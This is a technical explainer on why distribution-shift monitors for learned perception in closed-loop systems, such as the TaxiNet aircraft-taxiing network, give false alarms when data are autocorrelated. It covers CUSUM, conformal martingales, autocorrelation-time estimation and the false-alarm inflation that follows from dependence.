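# False alarms in distribution-shift tests on autocorrelated, closed-loop data

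## What a shift alarm promises and what it assumes about the data

A shift test raises an alarm when the distribution of a data stream appears to have changed. Engineers attach such tests to aircraft, cars and robots that run on learned components. The evidence that a learned component is safe usually comes from past or simulated operation, and it applies only while new data resemble the old. A shift test will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Whoever installs one has to state how often this will happen, and that rate depends on an assumption about normal data, most often that observations are independent.

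### The guarantee that a shift test protects

A much-studied example is TaxiNet, a neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft steer itself along a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a forward-facing camera sits on the right wing. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the aircraft is a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the cross-track error and θ the heading error. Steering the aircraft changes the camera's next view, so the system is a closed loop, in which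 measurements determine control actions and those actions affect later measurements.

Nobody has a usable formula for what a wing camera will record in every light, so the safety case is statistical. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks neural networks by sampling, includes a TaxiNet example. The simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise corrupts every image. After 100 metres, it should be within 1 metre of the centreline in at least 90% of runs, and the engineer wants 99.9% confidence that this requirement is met. One of the toolbox's two methods needs 126 runs to check this. The controller missed the 1-metre target, and the method returned a looser bound of 2.25 metres.

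Counting failures can also give a safety guarantee. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) starts N runs from independent states drawn from the deployment distribution and counts the k runs that fail. The chance that a new run is safe then follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 500 runs and no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99.4% of runs are safe.

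Both guarantees cover only runs from the sampled distribution, and a change in weather or light can take later runs outside it. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, varied the time of day and the cloud cover in a flight simulator, which changes the image even when the aircraft is in the same place. Such changes can have a large effect on the network. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated heading with 91.25% accuracy on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. A guarantee from bright runs is therefore of little use at dusk, and a shift test is meant to alert the operator to such a change.

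Some monitors infer a shift from a system's performance. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), for example, treats the violation of a robot's performance bound as evidence of a shift. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) object in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that performance can hold steady while conditions drift and then collapse, as when a bolt loosens slowly and falls out. Their shift test for a taxiing aircraft therefore monitors the inputs rather than whether the aircraft stays near the centreline. They also distinguish shift detection from anomaly detection, because one strange image may be a rare event under unchanged conditions, and a claim about a distribution needs several observations.

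### Five ways to state a false-alarm figure

The null hypothesis is the stated description of normal operation, and a false alarm is one raised while that description is still true. An alarm can therefore be correct when the change is harmless. For example, if the null hypothesis describes clear mornings, an alarm on an overcast afternoon is correct even if the aircraft tracks the centreline perfectly.

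Write τ for the number of the observation at which the first alarm comes, with τ = ∞ if none ever does. Under the null hypothesis, an engineer can promise a limit on any of these:

- The per-test level α: the chance of an alarm each time the rule makes a decision.
- The per-window probability P(τ ≤ m): the chance of at least one alarm within m observations.
- The per-episode probability: the chance of at least one alarm during an episode, which is one complete run of a task from a fresh start, such as one taxi run.
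- The average run length (ARL), E[τ]: the expected number of observations before the first false alarm when nothing has changed. Here the promise is a minimum.
- The probability of false alarm (PFA), P(τ < ∞): the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Some engineers quote it over a stated horizon instead of for all time.

When the null hypothesis covers many distributions, the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them, so Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, take the smallest ARL and the largest PFA over the whole class. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, uses PFA differently, for the probability that the alarm precedes the change, averaged over an assumed distribution for the time of the change. Readers of a data sheet therefore need to know which PFA it gives.

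At 20 frames a second, an ARL of 1,000,000 frames means that the first false alarm comes after about 13.9 hours on average. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two detectors described below, the time to the first false alarm is roughly exponential when observations are independent, so P(τ ≤ m) is about 1 − exp(−m/ARL). Half of all first false alarms then come within 9.6 hours, and the chance of one in the first hour (72,000 frames) is about 7%. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses the same approximation for hospital patients, where an ARL of 180 measurements means a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements.

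The approximation holds only for some detectors, because an ARL alone puts almost no limit on early alarms. A rule that raises an alarm on the first frame half the time and otherwise waits until frame 2,000,000 has an ARL of a million frames, yet it gives a false alarm at the start of half of all taxi runs. Some detectors also have a bound on early alarms. Saha and Ramdas build detectors for which a threshold of A guarantees an ARL of at least A and a chance of at most m/A of a false alarm within the first m observations. A 100-metre taxi run lasts 20 seconds, or 400 frames, so a threshold of 1,000,000 limits the per-episode probability to 0.04% if the detector restarts with each run.

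Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove two lower bounds on the ARL based on the per-test level α. If the chance of an alarm at each step is at most α whatever has happened before, a property called conditional validity, the ARL is at least 1/α. If the chance at each step is at most α only on average over all possible pasts, the ARL is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, about half as much. A rule that raises exactly one alarm in every block of a million frames, at a frame picked at random, attains this lower bound. Each frame has a one-in-a-million chance of an alarm, but the mean wait for the first alarm is 500,000.5 frames, or 6.9 hours.

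The ARL is not meaningful when operation comes in short runs, because τ cannot exceed the length of the run. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses a truncated ARL for factory runs of I inspections, counting a run without an alarm as I + 1. With 50 inspections and the same small chance of an alarm at each, a truncated ARL of I means a false alarm in about 4% of runs, not roughly one signal per run as the paper interprets it. For taxi runs, it is safer to state the per-episode probability of a false alarm directly.

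### Four descriptions of normal data

All of these figures are probabilities under the null hypothesis, so interpreting them requires a description of what normal data look like. Most shift tests use one of four descriptions.

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every observation comes from the same distribution and earlier observations give no information about later ones. They are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. They are stationary if shifting the time window does not change the joint distribution, so frames 1 to 10 have the same joint distribution as frames 501 to 510. The engineer may also have a correct conditional (one-step) model, which gives the distribution of each observation conditional on all earlier ones.

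I.i.d. data are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence is a product of identical factors, which is the same in any order. Exchangeable data are stationary because any block of observations can be moved to any other position without changing the joint distribution. The converse of each statement is false.

A stream can be exchangeable without being i.i.d. Suppose the weather fixes one brightness level for the whole day, and the frames scatter independently around it. Their order carries no information, but the early frames reveal the day's brightness and so help to predict the later ones. De Finetti's theorem implies that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated this way, by picking a distribution at random and then drawing i.i.d. observations from it. Exchangeable and i.i.d. data differ more when the dataset is finite. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain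 or not retrain*, note that randomly permuting a dataset makes it exchangeable without making it i.i.d.

For a stationary stream that is not exchangeable, record at each frame only whether the aircraft is to the left (L) or right (R) of the centreline. Let the first value be a fair coin flip, and let every later value repeat the one before it with probability 0.9. At any frame the chance of L is one half, and the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it starts, so the stream is stationary. Now compare two orderings of the same three values:

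P(L, L, R) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045

P(L, R, L) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

The first is nine times as likely as the second, but exchangeability would make them equally likely. The stream is autocorrelated, meaning that its values at different times are correlated. The correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring frames, 0.64 between frames two apart, and continues to shrink with distance. Exchangeability allows correlation only if it is the same between every pair of observations, so a stationary stream whose autocorrelation fades with distance is never exchangeable. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) uses streams of this kind, in which the next value depends on the present one, as the alternative that a test of exchangeability should detect.

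The conditional model is not part of this chain. "Repeat the last value with probability 0.9" is a correct one-step model of the left-right stream. A one-step model can also describe data that are not stationary, such as the cross-track error of an aircraft returning from a 5-metre offset. If the data are i.i.d. from a known distribution, that distribution is the one-step model at every step. But an engineer who knows only that the data are i.i.d., or only that they are stationary, does not have a one-step model.

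### The standard tools

Most tools begin by reducing each observation to a number, or score, such as an image's average brightness. The simplest tool is then a fixed-window mean test. Let μ₀ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the score in normal operation, and x̄ the average of w successive scores. The rule raises an alarm when

|x̄ − μ₀| > 3σ/√w.

The quantity σ/√w is the standard deviation of an average of w independent scores. If that average is also normally distributed, limits at 3σ/√w on either side of the mean give each test a 0.0027 probability of a false alarm. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) applies this to a factory that checks 30 windows an hour and gets an average run length (ARL) between false alarms of 1/0.0027, or about 370 windows, which takes 12.3 hours. A camera monitor that makes one decision a second, on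 separate windows of 20 frames, would reach 370 windows in a little over six minutes. To average 13.9 hours between false alarms, it would need a multiplier of about 4.26 instead of 3.

A window test discards everything before its window. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) accumulates evidence instead. It needs a density f₀ for normal data and a density f₁ for the change that the engineer fears. Each observation contributes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The rule keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it would go negative:

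Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Xie and colleagues show the trade-off on a simulated stream with unit variance whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see by eye. With b = 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations late. With b = 1 it would have been faster, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

A threshold of b guarantees an ARL of at least exp(b), so b = 13.8 is enough for an ARL of about 1,000,000. The delay after a change is then roughly b divided by the average of ℓ after the change. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, that average is 0.5 and the delay is about 28 frames. If the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average is 0.005 and the delay is about 2,760 frames, which is over two minutes.

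Shiryaev–Roberts, the usual rival of CUSUM, adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ), with R₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes when Rₙ reaches a threshold c. The proof of its ARL is short, and Vovk (2020), in *Testing randomness*, gives it in terms of money. A gambler puts one fresh dollar into a fair game at every step, and Rₙ is the total holding. Since the game is fair, the expected holding after n steps is n dollars. At the alarm the holding is at least c dollars, so the expected number of steps to reach it is at least c. CUSUM, with its threshold on the same scale (c = exp(b)), never raises its first alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does, so it inherits the bound.

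In this argument, "fair" means that when no shift has occurred, the ratio f₁/f₀ has an expected value of one given the past. I.i.d. data from f₀ satisfy this, and so do dependent data if f₀ and f₁ are the correct one-step densities given the past. Xie and colleagues describe this generalised CUSUM, which keeps the same form but uses conditional densities.

Often nobody knows f₀. Conformal p-values avoid the problem by using ranks. The engineer chooses a strangeness score, for instance the distance from an image to the nearest training image, and computes it for a set of normal calibration observations and for the new one. With n scores a₁, …, aₙ, the new one last, the conformal p-value is

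pₙ = (number of aᵢ greater than aₙ + u × number of aᵢ equal to aₙ) / n,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If four of 999 calibration scores exceed the new score and none ties with it, the p-value lies between 0.004 and 0.005. As the stream goes on, each new observation joins the comparison set for the next. If all the observations are exchangeable, the successive p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the score. A poor score costs detection power only.

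A test martingale turns such p-values into accumulated evidence. It is a nonnegative process that starts at one and whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value under the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with S₀ = 1, chooses before each step a nonnegative betting function f with an average of one over the interval from 0 to 1, and multiplies the capital by f(pₙ). Uniform p-values make every such bet fair. Ville's inequality then bounds the chance that the capital ever reaches c:

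P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

An alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has a PFA of at most 1%, however long the test runs. Luo and colleagues use this threshold with a different bet. A classifier guesses which of two taxi runs is more recent, and if the runs are exchangeable, it is right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the threshold from the starting capital takes at least 13 correct guesses. Each observation is a whole episode, so the test assumes that episodes are exchangeable. Running several martingales on the same data raises the bound. Vovk, Petej and colleagues run three, each with a threshold of 100, so the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is at most 3%.

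Limiting false alarms for all time can delay detection, because the gambler loses capital by continuing to bet against normal data. In Vovk's experiment with 9,298 handwritten digits in shuffled order, the capital ended at 0.0142, so a later change would have had to multiply it about 7,000-fold to reach 100. Saha and Ramdas describe a more severe limitation for null hypotheses of the form "i.i.d. from some distribution". A stream of only overcast images satisfies such a hypothesis, so the test must, with high probability, never raise an alarm on it. Under mild conditions, the test still has a positive probability of never raising an alarm when a finite number of clear images come first. The mean detection delay is then infinite, so any statement about delay has to take the form "within so many frames, with high probability".

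The usual remedy is to control the average run length (ARL) instead of the probability of a false alarm (PFA), by applying CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts to the ratios Sₙ/Sᵢ of the martingale's values. With alarm threshold c, both guarantee an ARL of at least c. For the CUSUM version, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) also show in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* that the long-run frequency of alarms is at most 1/c. They call these bounds very conservative and suggest finding the threshold by simulation. E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced in *E-detectors*, give the same kind of ARL guarantee for a wider range of null hypotheses.

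| Tool | Promise | Description of normal data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-window mean test | Per-test level; ARL of 1/α for separate windows | I.i.d., with known mean and standard deviation and a nearly normal window average |
| CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts | ARL of at least exp(b) or c | I.i.d. with known density, or a correct one-step model |
| Conformal p-value | Per-test level | Exchangeable |
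| Conformal test martingale with Ville's inequality | PFA of at most 1/c | Exchangeable |
| Conformal CUSUM, conformal Shiryaev–Roberts | ARL of at least c | Exchangeable |

No entry in the last column lists stationarity alone, but stationarity does support one modest rule. If the engineer knows the exact distribution of the score at a single frame, a fixed limit on that score has the same known chance α of an alarm at every frame. The weaker of Nguyen and Wang's two bounds then guarantees an ARL of at least (1 + 1/α)/2, however strongly the frames depend on one another.

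## Find out how the controller shapes the data, and measure the dependence

Consecutive camera frames from a taxiing aircraft look alike because the aircraft barely moves between them, and where it moves depends on the controller. An engineer can therefore derive much of the dependence between frames from the control loop, then measure the rest from a log.

### A one-line model of the loop

Let x(t) be the aircraft's true cross-track error, in metres to the right of the centreline, with one step per second. In each step, steering moves the aircraft sideways by u(t), and a disturbance such as a gust moves it by w(t):

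x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The controller works from the measured position, x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the perception error. It steers back by a fraction k of that reading, called the gain:

u(t) = −k(x(t) + e(t)).

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x(t + 1) = (1 − k)x(t) − k e(t) + w(t).

This model leaves out the heading, which the real controller also uses, but it shows where the dependence comes from. With no perception error and k = 0.1, each position is 0.9 times the last one plus a new disturbance, which makes the positions a first-order autoregressive process with coefficient 0.9. Even if the gusts are independent, positions h seconds apart have a correlation of 0.9 to the power h, which is 0.59 after five seconds and 0.12 after twenty. A gain of 1 would make the positions independent by removing the whole offset in one step, while a gain of 0 would let the aircraft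 wander without limit.

Faster sampling pushes the correlation coefficient between neighbouring frames towards one. If the aircraft still closes 10% of its offset each second but the log holds 20 frames a second, the coefficient is 0.9 to the power 1/20, or about 0.995. Readers of a data sheet therefore need the sampling interval to interpret a correlation coefficient.

The gain also sets how widely the positions scatter. If the disturbances have variance V, the positions settle to a variance of V/(1 − (1 − k)²), which is 5.26V for k = 0.1 and 2.78V for k = 0.2. Doubling the gain nearly halves the variance and lowers the correlation between positions one second apart from 0.9 to 0.8, even though the wind, the runway and the camera have not changed.

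### How feedback masks a fault

Now suppose that the aircraft is on the centreline in still air when someone knocks the camera mount, which adds a constant bias b to every reading. The controller steers against the bias, with k = 0.1, and after t seconds

measured position = b × 0.9ᵗ

true position = −b × (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

With a bias of 1 metre, the reading starts at 1 metre and falls to 0.35 metres after ten seconds and 0.12 metres after twenty. By then the aircraft is 0.88 metres left of the centreline, and it eventually settles 1 metre to the left. The earlier TaxiNet example required the aircraft to finish within 1 metre of the centreline, so this bias uses up the entire margin while the logged readings approach zero, as they would if the aircraft were tracking perfectly. Waiting longer does not help a monitor of the readings, because their deviations add up to only ten times the bias however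 long the run lasts. The steering command is −0.1 times the reading, so it also shrinks towards zero. To find the bias, the engineer needs another measurement of position, for example from satellite navigation.

A steady crosswind has a different effect. If it pushes the aircraft 0.1 metres to the right every second, the position settles 1 metre to the right and the steering command settles at 0.1 metres to the left per second. Many controllers also add up past errors and steer against the total, which is called integral control. That would bring the position back to zero, but the steering command would still have to cancel the wind.

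*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) lists weaker effects of outside disturbances and lower sensitivity to changes in the controlled system among the main things feedback achieves, so none of this is a defect in the controller. The better the controller does this, the less information the controlled output provides for a shift test.

### What the simple loop leaves out

Perception errors are rarely independent noise, because they depend on the aircraft's position and heading. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) sorted 11,108 TaxiNet images into three classes by true heading. The network chose the right class for 67.5%, 95.7% and 51.6% of the images in the respective classes. Heading persists from frame to frame, so the errors that depend on it do too. The controller determines how long the aircraft spends at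 each heading. If a retuned controller moved ten percentage points of running time from the best class to the worst, the network's overall accuracy would drop by 4.4 points, even if the network and the weather stayed the same.

The errors also depend on the aircraft's position. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a runway marking caused errors when the aircraft approached it from certain states, and the aircraft taxied successfully when the marking was out of view. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes simulations in which the aircraft veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it, where an intersection obscures the painted lines. At 5 metres a second, an aircraft takes 30 seconds to cover that stretch, so a single cause affects 600 consecutive frames.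 When the engineers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, which is equivalent to setting e to zero in the simple loop, every failure they had found disappeared.

Daylight affects tracking over hours. In the same simulations, the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it through a clear afternoon, causing tracking to fluctuate. Switching off shadows in the simulator removed the fluctuations. Dark stratus cloud made tracking much worse at 8 am, but at 2 pm the aircraft tracked better under stratus than under a clear sky. Two frames taken a minute apart share the same sun and cloud regardless of the controller's settings.

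The formula for the settled variance also assumes that the aircraft has been running a long time. Runs that start 5 metres off the line have an average position of 5 × 0.9ᵗ metres after t seconds, which is still 0.61 metres when the 100-metre taxi run ends at twenty seconds. The scatter around that average starts at zero and reaches 65% of its settled variance after five seconds. Early and late frames therefore have different distributions in every normal run, and a test that compares them will find a "shift" each time.

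An alarm may change the data that follow it. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a guard that checks each image, reads the camera again if the check fails, and puts the aircraft into a fail-safe state after too many failures in a row. About 17.9% of their images fail. They model each reading as an independent draw, which gives three failures in a row a probability of 0.6%. But readings a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so if one fails, the next probably will too. The true probability of three in a row could therefore be much closer to 17.9%.

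Once the guard has acted, the aircraft is under a different controller. Guarantees about the first alarm still hold, since they concern only the data up to that alarm, but guarantees about the long-run frequency of alarms hold only if the null hypothesis also describes operation after an intervention. Interventions also affect calibration logs. If a safety pilot takes over whenever the aircraft strays 3 metres, the log will contain hardly any readings beyond 3 metres, and the engineer will set the limits too tight for an aircraft without a safety pilot.

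### What process engineers learned from closed-loop data

For decades, chemical plants and factories have used automatic controllers together with control charts, which plot a measurement against alarm limits. They have learned that feedback can reverse the sign of a correlation. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) retells an example from a distillation column, where sending more condensed liquid back into the column (the reflux) makes the product purer. In the data logged under automatic control, however, high reflux went with low purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux when purity was low.

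The steering loop behaves in the same way. One unit of steering to the right moves the aircraft one unit to the right. But with k = 0.1 and no perception error, the controller steers right only when the aircraft is ten times that distance to the left, so in the log

x(t + 1) = −9u(t) + w(t).

Anyone who fitted a line to these data would conclude that steering right sends the aircraft left, nine times as far. A shift test trained on such correlations reflects the controller's rule as well as the physics, so it may raise an alarm when a pilot takes over, even though the aircraft has not changed. Siang and colleagues advise checking whether each control loop was logged as automatic or manual. They add that a controller can be on while some of its variables are out of service.

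Engineers also had to decide which signal to chart. Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, studied a process whose output is the control action plus a disturbance d(t), under the controller that makes the output's variance as small as possible. The disturbance depends on its own past and on random shocks a(t):

d(t) = φ d(t − 1) + a(t) − θ a(t − 1).

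This is the ARMA(1,1) model, which the measured position in the steering loop also follows when the perception errors are independent noise. Tsung showed that the controller transfers variation to the control action rather than destroying it. With φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, a disturbance with variance 1.25 leaves a variance of 1 in the output and 0.25 in the control action.

In simulations, Tsung then shifted the mean of the disturbance by two of its standard deviations and counted the observations until each chart raised an alarm. Both charts had an ARL of about 370 before the shift. Each figure below is an average over 10,000 runs.

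| φ | θ | Mean wait, chart of control action | Mean wait, chart of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Tsung's formulas explain the large gaps. With φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the output settles at 40% of the shift, and the control action compensates for the other 60%. The action's standard deviation is normally half the output's, so the shift moves the action by 2.7 of its own standard deviations and the output by 0.9. If φ and θ both change sign, the output moves by 2.7 standard deviations and the action by 0.9.

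An engineer seldom knows φ and θ well enough to choose between the output and the control action, so Tsung recommends monitoring both. Running two charts, each at the full permitted false-alarm rate, raises the overall rate. Splitting the permitted rate between the charts prevents this, as does using a single statistic that accounts for the correlation between output and action. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) add in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* that separate charts can make it easier to understand how a disturbance and the controller affect the process. Monitoring both signals is sound advice for a crosswind, but after the first few seconds neither chart would detect a camera bias in the steering loop.

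Tsung's controller also leaves an output with no autocorrelation, but its control action remains autocorrelated. The output chart could use the usual limits of three standard deviations, but Tsung had to find the limits for the action by simulation. Two signals from one loop can need very different corrections, so the engineer has to measure the dependence of the score that the shift test will use.

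### Measure the autocorrelation time

The most convenient procedure comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that produce random draws in which each draw is correlated with the ones before it. People who use these methods need to know how many independent draws their output is equivalent to. *Autocorrelation analysis & convergence*, a tutorial for the Markov chain Monte Carlo package emcee, explains the steps.

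Begin with a log of normal operation under one controller version in one mode, and remove the start-up period. Use the raw values, since interpolated ones are correlated by construction. Compute the score sₙ for each of the N observations, exactly as the shift test will compute it. The autocovariance at lag h is the average product of deviations h observations apart:

c(h) = average of (sₙ − s̄)(sₙ₊ₕ − s̄) over the N − h available pairs.

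Dividing by c(0) gives the autocorrelation function, ρ(h) = c(h)/c(0). The integrated autocorrelation time adds it up:

T = 1 + 2(ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(M)).

The average of N correlated scores is as precise as the average of N/T independent ones, and N/T is the effective sample size. For a first-order autoregressive stream with coefficient φ, T equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so the simple loop gives these values:

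| Gain k | Coefficient | Position variance | T in seconds | Effective observations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10.26V | 39 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.26V | 19 | 189 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.78V | 9 | 400 |
| 1 | 0 | V | 1 | 3,600 |

At 20 frames a second and k = 0.1, T is about 380 frames, which is still 19 seconds, so the extra frames add almost nothing to the precision of the average. A 20-second taxi run has 400 frames, but they estimate the average position only about as precisely as one or two independent readings would.

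Different scores from the same system can have different values of T. If the positions in the k = 0.1 loop are normally distributed, their squares have a T of 9.5 seconds, half that of the positions. A test for a change in spread then has about twice as many effective observations as a test for a change in the mean.

The sum needs a cut-off M because the estimated correlations at long lags are mostly noise, and adding up all of them makes T very unreliable. Stopping too early leaves out real correlation. The tutorial recommends the smallest M that is at least five times the T computed from lags up to M. Wolff (2003), in *Monte Carlo errors with less errors*, chooses M by balancing the noise against the part of the sum left out, and advises plotting T against M to check that the curve levels off around the chosen value. Wolff's autocorrelation time is half of emcee's, so confusing the two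 changes the effective sample size by a factor of two.

### How long the log has to be

An hour of data from the k = 0.1 loop, logged once a second, gives each long-lag correlation a standard error of about 0.05. That is enough to see the general shape of the autocorrelation function. T needs more data because it adds up many of these noisy values. Wolff's formula puts its relative standard error at roughly

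2√((M + ½ − T/2)/N).

The effective sample size has the same relative error, since it is N divided by T. The emcee tutorial cites the physicist Alan Sokal's recommendation of at least 1,000T observations, or 5.3 hours for this loop. With that much data, the error is about 13% when M is five times T, and about 8% with Wolff's shorter cut-off.

The tutorial also suggests that a length of 50T, or 16 minutes here, is often enough. An engineer with one log should not rely on this, because the formula gives an error of about 60% at that length with the tutorial's own cut-off. The package averages over many parallel chains, 32 in the tutorial's examples, and an engineer with 32 separate logs could do the same. Wolff's version for several runs measures deviations from the average over all runs, but multiplies them together only within each run. Each run must still be much longer than the correlations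 of interest, so 20-second taxi runs are too short when T is 19 seconds.

Fitting an autoregressive model can help when long logs are not available. For the k = 0.1 loop, a 16-minute log determines the coefficient to within about 0.014, and therefore T to within about 15%. In the tutorial's example, a fitted model gave sensible answers even when the log was only about as long as T. That accuracy depends on the model having the right form, and the tutorial gives no guarantee that the approach will work elsewhere.

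A more serious problem is slow variation that doesn't show up in a short log. Suppose that 90% of a score's variance comes from steering, with a T of 19 seconds, and 10% comes from daylight, whose correlation decays with a time constant of one hour, giving a T of 7,200 seconds. The score's true T is 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 7,200, or about 737 seconds. In a ten-minute log the light hardly changes, and subtracting the log's average removes most of its contribution. The engineer would estimate a T near 19 seconds and expect about 2,300 effective observations from a twelve-hour day, when the real number is about 60.

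Schaefer and Virotta (2010), in *Autocorrelations in Hybrid Monte Carlo Simulations*, measured how large this error can be, using a very long quark simulation whose slowest relevant component had a time constant of about 330 units. They cut the record into pieces of 3,500 units, each about ten time constants long, and analysed each piece by the standard method. The method underestimated the error of the average in every piece, by up to a factor of two, which corresponds to a T four times too small. The standard method can therefore underestimate T even when a log looks long enough, and this always makes a shift test look better than it is.

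In *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations*, Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta (2010) offer a partial remedy. They estimate the slow time constant from another quantity that shows the slow component clearly, then add a tail to the sum for the score of interest. In emcee's units, the tail is twice the slow time constant multiplied by the correlation at the cut-off. If that correlation is too small to distinguish from zero, they use twice its standard error instead. For a taxiing aircraft, the slow quantity could be average image brightness, logged over many days. The remedy still requires a log much longer than the slow time constant, and it doesn't account for a slower component that nobody has looked for. Schaefer and colleagues warn that correlations that outlast the whole record can't be found in it; a log covering only June, for example, can't be used to measure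 seasonal variation.

### Decide whether a retuned controller counts as a shift

Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the aircraft track better and changes the distribution of its positions. Whether a resulting alarm is false depends on the null hypothesis. The alarm is correct if the null hypothesis is that positions have a variance of 5.26V. It is false if the null hypothesis is only that gusts and perception errors behave as they did during calibration, and in that case the test should have taken the steering command into account.

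Operators of large industrial plants often change the operating conditions on purpose. Li, Zhao and Huang (2018), in *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control*, attribute unnecessary alarms to methods that cannot tell such changes from faults. They monitor the distribution of the values separately from how the values change over time. After a planned change, the controller settles the plant around its new setpoint, so the values shift but their step-to-step changes stay much the same. A serious fault disturbs both the distribution of the values and their step-to-step changes.

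The idea works for the retuned aircraft, whose position variance falls by 47% while the variance of its step from one second to the next rises by only 6%. If the variance of the gusts doubled instead, both variances would double. But a steady crosswind also shifts the positions without altering the steps, so this approach would class it as a planned change. The camera bias disturbs the steps only at the moment it appears. Faults that the controller can compensate for, including the metre of unseen offset, look like normal operation on either measure.

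It is better to judge a controller change by the guarantee that the alarm protects. The TaxiNet guarantees came from whole runs under one controller, so they no longer apply once the gain changes, even if the new gain makes the aircraft safer. The engineer can detect such a change without a statistical test by logging the controller's version and mode with every frame. The engineer can then name both in the null hypothesis and recalibrate whenever either changes.

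If a controller adjusts its own gain while running, the null hypothesis has to cover every permitted gain, so the false-alarm rate is the highest rate at any of them. Suppose the gain k can vary between 0.1 and 0.2 and the positions are normally distributed. Limits set at three standard deviations for k = 0.2 would falsely flag 0.27% of readings at that gain, but 2.9% at k = 0.1. Limits set for k = 0.1 avoid this but make the test less sensitive at k = 0.2, where they lie 4.1 standard deviations out.

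## Work out how far dependence inflates false alarms

An engineer who has measured the autocorrelation of a score can calculate how that autocorrelation changes the false-alarm rate of a test designed for independent data. The effect differs greatly between window averages, CUSUM and betting tests, and for some tests dependence makes false alarms rarer.

### A fixed window

The fixed-window mean test sets its limits in multiples of σ/√w, which leaves out the covariance between each pair of scores in the window. In a first-order autoregressive stream with coefficient r, scores h frames apart have a correlation of rʰ, and a window of w frames contains w − h such pairs. The variance of the average is therefore (σ²/w) × F, where

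F = 1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − h/w)rʰ for h from 1 to w − 1.

Summing the series gives

F = (1 + r)/(1 − r) − 2r(1 − rʷ)/(w(1 − r)²).

The first term is the autocorrelation time T, counted in frames. The second corrects for the length of the window, which contains few pairs of frames that are far apart.

With r = 0.9 and a window of 100 frames, F is 19 − 1.8 = 17.2, so the average varies √17.2 = 4.15 times as widely as the test assumes. A two-sided 5% test has its limits at 1.96 assumed standard deviations, which is only 0.47 of the true ones. A normally distributed average falls outside those limits 64% of the time. The same calculation for other coefficients, with a window of 100 frames, gives these false-alarm rates per test:

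| r | F | Nominal 5% test | Nominal 0.27% test (limits at 3σ/√w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.34 | 0.07% | under 0.0001% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.96 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 64% | 47% |
| 0.995 | 85 | 83% | 75% |

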